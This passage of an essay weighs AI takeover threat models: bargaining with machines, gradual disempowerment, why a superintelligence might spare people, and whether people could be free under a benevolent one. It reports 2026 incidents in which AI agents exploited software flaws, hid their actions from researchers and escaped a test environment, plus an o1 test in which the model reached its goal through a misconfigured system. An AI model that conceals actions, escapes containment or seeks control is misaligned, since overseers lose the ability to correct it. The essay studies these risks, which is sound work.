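The break-ins of 2026 are the most relevant evidence so far. According to Ma, OpenAI's agents had instructions to find a way to exploit a software flaw. Hundreds of them worked together in the attack on Hugging Face and hid what they had done from the researchers. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports LeCun's view that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures and do not point to a threat to human existence. The two accounts are compatible. Engineers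 failed to contain the systems, and the systems pursued a goal by taking steps that nobody had told them to take, as the argument about subgoals predicts.

None of the reports describes a model trying to gain lasting power over people. Google's break-ins happened during a test of hacking ability, so the model's hacking is not surprising. The incidents make the first few steps of the seizure argument more believable but provide little evidence about the last one. They also count against LeCun's assumption that people able to build such machines would be too sensible to let them loose without adequate safeguards.

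### Leaving or making a deal

A machine powerful enough to defeat people might gain little by doing so. It would need no air or farmland, and it could get nearly all the energy and materials it wanted away from Earth, which receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that having plenty elsewhere is no reason to give up what is close at hand, just as a billionaire does not give money to a stranger merely because he would never miss it. The machine would also have to start from Earth, where people own the rockets, and it might worry that the people it left behind would build a rival. There would probably be many machines, and if most left but a few stayed to run the power grid, people would still have to deal with those few.

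Others think machines and people would reach an agreement. Hanson has argued that machines would want a system of law for dealing with one another and would hesitate to undermine it by robbing humans. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose by fighting humans.

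A simple model of bargaining shows how far this could help. Suppose people and a machine are dividing things worth 100 in total. They can agree on a split or fight. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side loses 10.

| Machine's chance of winning | What it expects from a fight | What people expect from a fight | What people could keep in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
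| 90% | 80 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| 99% | 89 | −9 | 0 to 11 |

In every row, some deal is better for both sides than fighting, which supports those who expect bargaining. But what people can keep shrinks as the machine gets stronger, and if the machine lost nothing by fighting, the most they could keep in the last row would be 1. A deal may therefore prevent violence and still leave machines in control of nearly everything.

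The deal also has to last. If the machine's chance of winning rises from 50 to 99 per cent after they sign, it will have a reason to demand new terms. A court can hold the stronger of two people to a contract because the state is stronger than either. Nothing could hold the machine to its deal in this way unless machines enforced the law against one another on people's behalf.

### Drifting into dependence

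Machines could take control without a fight and without seeking power. The best-known statement of this idea is in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people and injured many more with bombs, mostly sent by post. The Washington Post printed the manifesto in September 1995, after he promised to stop the bombings if a major newspaper published it.

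Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made one passage famous by quoting it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired in April 2000. He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and did not learn until he turned the page that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski a murderer and criminally insane, but he thought the argument needed an answer.

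Kaczynski thought people might "drift into a position of such dependence" on machines that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He did not expect people to give machines all their power deliberately, or machines to take it. Instead, as society grew more complicated and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more decisions because those decisions produced better results. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep everything running would be too complex for people to make. The machines would then be in effective control, and switching them off "would amount to suicide".

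The passage is persuasive because people could have a good reason for each step. Letting a machine schedule a hospital's operations may save lives, and so may letting it choose the treatments. A health ministry might then sensibly let it divide the budget between hospitals. Machines could end up running the health service without anyone having decided that they should.

People can depend on something without being ruled by it, however. Millions would die if the electricity grid failed for good, but the grid does not govern anyone, presumably because it makes no decisions about how people should live. Patients depend on a surgeon's decisions, but those who distrust one surgeon can go to another. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people depend on the machines' decisions, cannot judge those decisions and have nobody else to turn to. If several companies sold competing systems, people could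 replace one machine with another, though they would still be choosing between machines.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kaczynski assumed that people would hand decisions over to machines because the machines made better ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) needs only the weaker assumption that firms, governments and others who rely on machines will outcompete those who don't. A company that insists on human approval for every investment may make wiser decisions than its rivals and still lose its customers to them.

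Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they could not work without people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and the buyer has money because somebody pays them to work. Voting and boycotts also help, but the researchers think the need for human work matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

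| | Why it has needed people | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers receive about 60 per cent of income | Money stops going mainly to workers, who then have less to spend |
| Culture | Ideas spread only through people, and those that ruin their followers tend to die out with them | Machines create and spread ideas, including ones that harm people |
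| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and most people have to obey willingly | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and rulers have less reason to listen to citizens |

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The process might also look like success for a long time. In the model of automation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

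Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get land, energy or food because machines can put these to more profitable use. They argue that either outcome could occur even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

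People could keep power without working, either by owning the machines and living on the profits or by voting for a government that shared the profits out. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people prosperous. But ownership is only as secure as the state that protects it, and they doubt that the state would stay loyal to people it no longer needed.

Governments that can live on oil money need less from their citizens, so oil-rich countries are a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes,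 at least if they are well established beforehand. However, Norway still needs its citizens as teachers, police officers and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen if machines did that work too.

The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues among others, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such scenarios share. If machines remained poor at the kind of judgement that METR found them lacking, employers and governments would still need people for it, though a few such jobs would do little for everyone else's bargaining power.

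### Slow change and many machines

Vinding points out that even a future dominated by AI could take many forms. A democratic government mostly holds power in its country, and even North Korea's government is far from having absolute power. Machines could hold anything from a majority in an elected government to total control. He also thinks such a future, if it comes at all, could take decades or centuries to arrive, and that power would more likely be spread across an economy of machines than concentrated in a single machine.

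These points count against a sudden takeover by a single machine. They also bear on whether people could prevent a takeover, because slow change would give them time to notice mistakes, and rival machines might expose one another. But slow change offers no protection against a handover, which is already gradual, and Vinding himself notes that a gradual process can also fix the future permanently. Competition between machines would not necessarily leave people in charge either. European empires kept a close check on one another in nineteenth-century Africa, but Africans did not remain in control.

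### Proposals to stop it

People built these machines and could refuse to build more capable ones, unless competition makes that impossible, as Good came to believe.

Hinton thinks people must act before they have proof, because "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called this figure "not grounded on science", and Hinton answered that nobody would get on a bus that had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Huang is right that the number is a judgement, not a measurement. But the case for precautions would be much the same at 2 per cent, so to rebut it Huang would need to show that the risk is very small, not just that the estimate is unscientific.

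In the autumn of 2026, politicians, scientists and a leading AI company all proposed limits.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Work on the most advanced systems would have to stop until the department had made safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing such a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The government would also have to seek international agreements on a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from earlier that month, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death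 penalty" for companies.

That summary defined superintelligence as including any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. This standard is far lower than Bostrom's, and some people would say the best models of 2026 had already met it. The bill would also ban any system with even one "precursor" trait, such as the ability to deceive humans or to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw existing models, since by the sponsors' own account they can already automate such research. This reading of the bill seems correct, though some supporters may regard that effect as a merit. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested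 a "skinny bill" covering only AI that builds better AI, which he thought might attract some Republicans.

**An international containment body.** On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter about AI models capable of cyberattacks. They called for an international body to set standards for containing these models and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. Developers would have to keep new models disconnected from outside networks at first and accept independent oversight. Six large companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House a month earlier, Reuters notes, but it had no formal means of enforcement. The scientists did not think voluntary promises were enough. Their proposal is much narrower than the bill, since it would not stop anyone from building a more intelligent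 machine.

On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To go past each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI also wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Many people who work on alignment would have resisted this reason for limits a few years earlier.

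OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely words, and lower scores are better. The measure is precise, but language models have long been better than people at predicting the next word, so it does not directly measure how far a model exceeds people at planning or persuasion. OpenAI also did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one did not. Downes (2026), in a note also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.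 But the company could reverse that decision at any time, and an agreement would need to bind companies that wanted to continue.

All three proposals aim mainly to limit what machines can do. But a handover depends at least as much on what people let machines do, and governments and companies could give away many decisions to systems that stayed below every one of these limits. The department in the Sanders and Casar bill might be able to prevent some of this when it approved systems for release, but it would have to be willing to reject a machine that was safe, popular and better at the job than the people it replaced.

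## Why a superintelligence might keep humans, as pets or out of kindness

If machines took control, whether people lived or died would depend on the machines' goals for them. Many writers have assumed that the machines would keep people alive, often with a joke about pets. But people keep animals for several reasons, some of which protect the animals much better than others.

### Minsky's pets and Shannon's dogs

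The best-known version of the joke comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Marvin Minsky on what might happen if a computer running the economy or the nuclear defences put efficiency above its ethical instructions. Minsky said that people might never regain control, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He meant this as a warning, and said he had also told the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research, "again and again" that the field was entering dangerous territory.

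Minsky later insisted that the article had misquoted him, but he was complaining about a different line, a prediction that a machine would match the average human within "three to eight years". There seems to be no record of him disowning the remark about pets. Still, Darrach was not a careful reporter. He misspelt the name of the robot Shakey and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky probably made the remark, though perhaps not in those exact words.

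Minsky worried less about this in later life. According to the encyclopedia article *Marvin Minsky*, he imagined a machine that seized the Earth's resources to build computers for solving the Riemann hypothesis, but found such scenarios "hard to take seriously" because he expected people to test AI thoroughly before using it. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026 without a machine seizing the Earth's resources. His faith in testing looks less sound, since some of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

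Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, pictured a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans. He made the comparison in an interview that first appeared in the August 1987 issue of Omni magazine, after Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily. Earlier in the interview, Liversidge had asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him, and Shannon had said that he had always been on the machines' side. The popular version of the quote, printed in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, combines the two answers into a single sentence, in which he says he is rooting for the machines.

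Someone had joined the two answers by the week of Shannon's death in 2001, when Fehlinger (2001) forwarded the result to a mailing list in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*. The joined version makes Shannon sound eager for machines to rule, but when a journalist visited him in 1989, he doubted that they "would take over", according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*.

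### Five reasons to keep people

Neither man explained why machines would want pets. There are at least five possible reasons, and each depends on a different assumption about the machine.

| Reason | What must be true of the machine | Closest case among animals |
|---|---|---|
| Affection | It values people's company or happiness | Pet dogs |
| Curiosity | It wants to study living people, and records of them would not be enough | Zoo animals, and wild gorillas that scientists follow |
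| Usefulness | People do something for it that is worth more than the resources they use up | Sheepdogs, and perhaps ants if anyone could talk to them |
| Low cost | It cares at least slightly whether people live | Anthills on land that nobody wants |
| Care built in by its makers | The makers succeeded, and the care lasts | Dogs that shepherds breed to guard sheep |

Dogs are the most encouraging example of human affection for another species. Many owners spend far more on a dog than it could ever earn, and grieve when it dies. But people first made dogs easy to love, by breeding the tamest wolves and reshaping their descendants over thousands of years. Across much of Europe and North America, people also shot and poisoned the wolves that stayed wild. A machine that loved people the way people love dogs might similarly prefer an altered version, more trusting and less trouble, and have little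 interest in keeping people as they are. Owners also decide whether their dogs may breed, and shelters kill healthy dogs that nobody wants.

It is also unclear where a machine's affection would come from. People probably feel affection for puppies partly because humans evolved to respond to babies. A machine has no such history, so it would have to learn affection in training.

Curiosity seems more likely in a machine built for research. A superintelligence might be interested in people because they created it, and scientific interest has helped some animals. The number of mountain gorillas has risen from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000, after decades in which researchers studied them and rangers guarded them. But much of the money for this work came from tourists and from donors who simply wanted gorillas to exist.

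A machine that kept humans only out of curiosity could need far fewer of them. Zoos can sustain a species with a few hundred animals. A machine might learn all it wanted from a few thousand people, or scan their brains and run the copies whenever it had a question, which most people would probably not count as survival. Curiosity can also lead to cruelty. Researchers kept chimpanzees in laboratories for decades and infected them with hepatitis. For two cultures to live side by side, as Clarke pictured, the machine would therefore have to want people to have lives of their own, as well as find them interesting.

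### Trading with ants

A superintelligence might keep humans without loving them if their work were worth paying for. This hope usually rests on comparative advantage, which implies that a person could sensibly write textbook chapters while a machine that was better at mathematics proved theorems. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) accepts that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

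Yudkowsky objects that the rule covers the choice between trading with another country and leaving it alone, but not the choice between trading with it and taking its land. Suppose a field can either feed one person, whose work is worth 1 a day to the superintelligence, or hold solar panels that power machines whose work is worth 50. The superintelligence would get at most 1 a day by trading with the person, but 50 by taking the field.

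The rule also assumes that workers go on existing however little they earn. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many no longer earned enough to pay for their hay, and their owners sent them to slaughter.

People who doubt that machines would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this is because we can't tell ants what we want or what we are offering, even though their work would be worth paying for. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so $5 would be a good wage. For that, the ants could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks, or leave a kitchen to avoid being poisoned. Machines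 can talk to us, so the obstacle to trading with ants would not arise.

Grace is right about the ants, but the correction helps people less than it seems to. Ants can do some things that people can't, but she acknowledges that machines may eventually do everything people can. People would then be less useful to machines than talking ants would be to us. They could still offer to get out of the way, as the ants in her example give up the kitchen for a plate of honey in the garden, but a machine would never give them more for this than the resources it would need to remove them by force.

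Humanity would also find it harder than an ant colony to keep a bargain. Some people would accept payment and sabotage the machines anyway, which would make a deal with everyone else less valuable. Trade would probably protect people best in the early years, while machines still needed them to dig mines and repair power stations.

### The price of sunlight

If keeping people cost almost nothing, they might not need to earn their keep. A machine with the whole solar system at its disposal could surround the Sun with collectors and leave a gap for the Earth. How much it would lose is easy to work out. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions. From the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.4 × 10^6 metres at a distance *d* of about 1.5 × 10^11 metres. The share of the light that falls on it is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius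 *d*:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

That comes to about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or roughly one part in two billion.

Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who then had about $170 billion, and gets $77. Arnault has no reason to give that to a stranger. Similarly, a machine that cared nothing for people would gain a little by closing the gap in its solar collectors and lose nothing it valued.

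If keeping humans takes little effort, a weak motive is more likely to be enough, but it seems a superintelligence would still need some motive. Builders seldom move an anthill before they pour concrete on it, although it would take a few minutes, because they don't care about the ants.

A machine might instead have modest goals that never require all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks companies are training AIs not to be like this, citing a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a secret, but the program had failed to start. o1 searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the secret. Companies reward such persistence because it solves hard problems. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it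 a failure and build another.

The example shows that a model can be persistent at a task, which is different from seeking unlimited resources. A chess program, for instance, tries to win the game but doesn't pursue anything outside it. If there were many superintelligences, however, a single one that sought unlimited resources would be enough to use up the sunlight, unless the others stopped it.

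Sparing humans may also take much more than one part in two billion of a superintelligence's resources. That figure applies to a machine that already controls the Sun's entire output. While machines had only the Earth to work with, people would be living on much of the best land and using most of the electricity, so sparing them could mean giving up a large share of the available resources. People would also be more dangerous to the machines at this stage than at any later one.

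*On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that an ideal computer would need mass. A machine that wanted to take the Sun apart would have to give up nearly all of that mass to leave the Sun shining. It could light the Earth with fusion lamps instead, and giving the Earth full sunlight for a billion years would use only about four trillionths of the Sun's mass. But the machine would then have to actively provide light for people, rather than just leave a gap for sunlight to reach them.

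### How little kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that machines might well have the small motive this calculation requires. By kindness he meant caring, at least slightly, whether weaker creatures get what they want. People are kind in this sense to some degree, and he estimated that humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the interests of whatever weak creatures existed. A machine could be far less kind than people and still keep everyone alive.

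| Share of the Sun's output | Watts | Compared with the sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 3.8 × 10^20 | About 2,200 times as much |
| One billionth | 3.8 × 10^17 | About twice as much |
| One trillionth | 3.8 × 10^14 | About 1/450 |

A billionth of the Sun's output would cover all the sunlight Earth receives. A trillionth would be too little for that, but it would still be about 475 times the power that eight billion human bodies use, at 100 watts each. People could probably live on that, though not on the Earth as we know it.

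Christiano asked how anyone could be confident that machines would have almost no kindness, when the only highly intelligent minds we know of have some. He did not claim that machines would be kind. AI systems learn from what people have written, and their makers reward them for treating people well. If a machine ends up with a messy mix of motives, as people did, there are many ways a little kindness could be among them.

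One objection is that humans have picked out kindness, one of their own traits, and assumed that other minds will share it, much as if they had picked a taste for ice cream. Christiano answered that any species building a superintelligence would want to know whether it would be kind, so people did not choose the question because of a human quirk. Yudkowsky has argued that human kindness came from an unusual history, in which our ancestors lived among relatives, needed favours from their neighbours and were not clever enough to track exactly who owed what. Christiano thought that a long list of separate causes made kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds might have causes of their own. Humans are a single example, which is weak evidence, but it seems enough to make near-certainty in either direction unreasonable.

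Nate Soares, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a different problem. Most ways of caring about weaker creatures might not suit those creatures. A machine might grant people one wish after another until they ended up in a situation they would never have chosen. It might also try to improve them. Soares guessed that humans who met a young alien species would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than simply give it what it wanted. Christiano replied that most people who try to help someone and find that the person hates it will try something else. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that a machine would keep people and change them rather than kill them.

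Slight kindness does little to protect farm animals. Many people dislike chickens suffering and would pay a little to prevent it, but people still kill billions of chickens a year because they like eating them. Weak kindness helps only when no stronger motive opposes it, and a machine might have such a motive. Christiano himself estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, because of conflict and rapid industrial growth.

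### Hinton's mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton said at a conference in August 2025 that technology companies should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expected any clever AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, according to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*. He therefore thought that people could not control a superintelligence by dominating it.

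Hinton found only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. He told Zhao (2025) that a mother cannot tolerate the sound of her baby crying. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he says evolution put "a huge amount of work" into giving babies this power. In remarks quoted by Futurism, he argued that the only good outcome is a machine that looks after people as a parent would, because otherwise it would replace them.

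He repeated the proposal in 2026, at a meeting in New York and again in October at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), ABC Color's report from the festival, begins by comparing AI to a tiger cub that may eat its owners when it grows up. The owners have to stay stronger than the tiger, which eventually becomes impossible, whereas a baby doesn't have to be stronger than its mother.

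Hinton's best argument is that a machine whose goal is to look after people might protect that goal from change. He said that most of these machines would not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. By October 2026 he seemed less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that he questioned whether the drive would last in systems that could rewrite their own code. A machine might refuse any change that it knew would make it care less, but it could still make a mistake, or let the goal shift slightly with each new version until little of it was left.

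Nobody yet knows how to build a maternal instinct into an AI. TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* reports that Hinton admits the technical details are unclear. Evolution produced the instinct over millions of generations in which the babies of careless mothers tended to die, and nobody could repeat that process with humanity in the babies' place. Developers can reward a model for looking after people during training, but they can reward only what they observe, so a model that looks after people because it expects a reward may score as well as one that cares about them.

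Shepherds have had some success with a similar problem by breeding large guard dogs and raising the puppies among the flock. Most of these dogs grow up to protect sheep they could easily kill, though some young ones injure lambs in play. A shepherd can retrain or replace a bad dog, but people might not get a second try with a superintelligence.

Critics have attacked almost every part of the comparison:

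- **Dignity.** Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose work helped machines learn to recognise images, thinks Hinton has framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI that respects human dignity and leaves people able to act for themselves, and does not think anyone should be asked to give these up. Her objection is strongest while people can still decide what to build. If somebody builds an uncontrollable superintelligence anyway, it would be better for people to be its babies than to be in its way.
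- **Biology.** TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that a mother's care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and the simulation might stop when its incentives changed. The article adds that maternal instinct is itself partly a myth, since people's experience of pregnancy and caring for children varies so much.
- **What AI is.** TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes a dispute among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a tool for making predictions. Instincts might make little sense in a prediction tool. But agents built from such tools already pursue goals, and people need those goals to be safe whatever the agents are.

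Both biological objections have partial answers. Adoptive parents and many fathers are devoted to babies they did not give birth to, so love for a child does not depend on one set of hormones. A machine also would not have to care in a human way. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares such a machine to image-recognition systems, which make some errors that no person would make and can still be reliable enough to use. It also warns that relying on strange motives to stop a smarter-than-human machine from seeking power would be extremely dangerous. Thagard's point about incentives is harder to answer, because people would be trusting the machine in circumstances where nobody had tested it.

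Hinton also exaggerates how much a baby controls. Its crying can get its mother to meet its needs, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and who may hold it. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas people might stay dependent on the machine permanently, so even kind care might not leave them free.

A mother also has only a few children. A machine caring for eight billion people would constantly have to choose between them, and an instinct to respond to crying would not help it decide what to do when two countries wanted the same river.

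### Treating machines well

Another hope is that machines will be good to people if people are good to them first. In *We’re Toast*, Duke (2026) discusses Hinton's claim that AI is already conscious and asks whether being "just" and "nice" to a self-aware machine would secure its good will. This approach would rely on something like gratitude, whereas giving machines property and contracts is meant to give them something to lose.

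A superintelligence might keep humans in return for their help, but only if it had interests that people could serve and wanted to repay them even when it no longer needed anything from them. People often return favours because they expect to meet again and may need help themselves. A machine far stronger than humanity would not have that reason. It might be grateful anyway, but gratitude, like kindness, would have to be built in or arise by luck.

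People are not consistently grateful to the animals that serve them. Police dogs often retire to live with their handlers, but a great many working horses were slaughtered after years of no less faithful service.

A more promising argument is that a machine might spare people because it could one day face a more powerful machine, perhaps one it had built itself. It would then want the strong to spare the weak, so it might follow that rule in its own treatment of people. But this would help the machine only if the stronger one could find out how it had treated people, and cared. Machines might also agree to spare one another but not people.

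Treating AI systems well could be worthwhile even if it earned no gratitude or kindness in return. A machine that expects people to delete it or work it without limit has a reason to act against them first, and people can remove that reason by treating it decently. If AI systems can suffer, people also owe them decent treatment for their own sake.

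## Whether humans could be free under a benevolent machine

A superintelligence that was kind to people, for whatever reason, might keep them safe, cure their diseases and hardly ever get in their way. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that they would be its slaves all the same. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, begins with Minsky's remark about pets and supposes that the machine really would be friendly. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

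1. People should want to be free.
2. A person is free only if nobody dominates them.
3. To dominate people is to be able to interfere in their choices at will, whether or not one ever does so.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence would have this ability.
5. So people would not be free under a friendly superintelligence, and they have strong reason not to create one.

### Pettit's account of domination

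Sparrow took his definition of domination from Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton who revived an ancient Roman idea of freedom. The Romans contrasted free citizens with slaves, who depended on the will of a master, or *dominus*. Under the three conditions Pettit set out in 1997, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

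Suppose a slave visits his sister every Sunday, and his kind owner has never stopped him. The owner could interfere by locking him up. However kind and sensible the owner is, his power is arbitrary, meaning unchecked, because he needs nobody's permission and would face no penalty. Visiting his sister is a choice the slave could otherwise make for himself. This case therefore meets all three conditions every Sunday, even though the owner does nothing.

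Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts not only force as interference but also attaching a penalty to an option or misleading someone about what it involves. A superintelligence could interfere with a person's career just by keeping her from hearing about a job in another city.

On a more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared this kind of freedom to having every door open. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them at will. Berlin had pointed out that prisoners cannot free themselves by learning to like prison, and it would be just as odd if a slave could free himself by charming his owner into leaving him alone.

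A well-kept dog may sleep on the sofa and run loose in the park, but its owner decides when it goes out. A dog probably doesn't want to run its own life, so it loses less than a person would in its place. A kind machine would have similar power over people, but the example of a slave better explains why they would object to it.

Pettit does not think all power is domination, since governments have to tax people and punish crimes. He thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom if citizens share control of it and can effectively contest its decisions in elections, in the courts, in the media and on the streets. He suggests a "tough-luck test", under which someone who learns that the state will build a prison near her home should have reason to think she was unlucky, and that the decision didn't depend on officials being hostile to her.

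Pettit uses the "eyeball test" for relations between individuals. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere. A slave fails the test even if he gets on well with his owner, because he has good reason to avoid annoying him.

### Why friendliness might not be enough

A friendly machine might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow accepts that AI can serve people in this way, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must explain themselves, and others must be able to stop them if the explanation is unconvincing. Citizens can ultimately overthrow their government, but people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one, so it would do what people wanted only for as long as it chose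 to.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. If the alcoholic asked for this and can get the key back, he is using his friend to control himself. But if the friend decides when to return the key, the friend has become his master, even if he drinks less.

Sparrow also thinks that people would fail the eyeball test with a superintelligence because they would not be its equals, and that they would try to please it as cats and dogs try to please their owners. But Pettit's test allows for large differences in wealth and influence, and an ordinary person can look a brilliant physicist in the eye. People would fail the test because of the machine's power over them, and its intelligence would matter only as the source of that power.

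Some philosophers doubt that a machine can dominate anyone. According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because algorithms have no will of their own. This is plausible for a program that calculates everyone's tax by the same published rules. But Pettit counts any system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of them. A superintelligence that planned its own work would meet that definition, whether or not it was conscious. Sparks and Jayaram also recognise that an algorithm may carry out the will of its makers, who can dominate others.

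### Is unused power really so bad?

*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) explains that Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter have questioned whether we need Pettit's account of freedom. They suspect that a theory based on interference can explain the same harms. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* describes one such theory, in which people are unfree only to the extent that interference is likely. On this view, people would be almost completely free under a reliably kind machine.

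Even then, the machine would have to stay benevolent for a very long time. If its chance of turning against people were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance over a century would be about 10 per cent. At 1 in 100, it would be about 63 per cent. Under a theory based on probability, people could therefore still have good reason to object to permanent rule by a machine that was very unlikely to harm them in any particular year.

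Pettit thinks probability is only part of the problem. He distinguishes living under someone's power from merely facing the possibility that someone will acquire it. Suppose a burglar might move to town and break into a woman's house, while a neighbour already has a key that he took without asking. Even if both are equally unlikely to enter, she has an extra complaint against the neighbour, because he already has power over her and she can demand the key back.

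The philosopher Niko Kolodny raises a different challenge. He thinks people object to having a master mainly because it places another person above them. On his account, only individual human beings can rank above or below one another in this way, which rules out states and presumably machines. He accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but thinks this is less serious.

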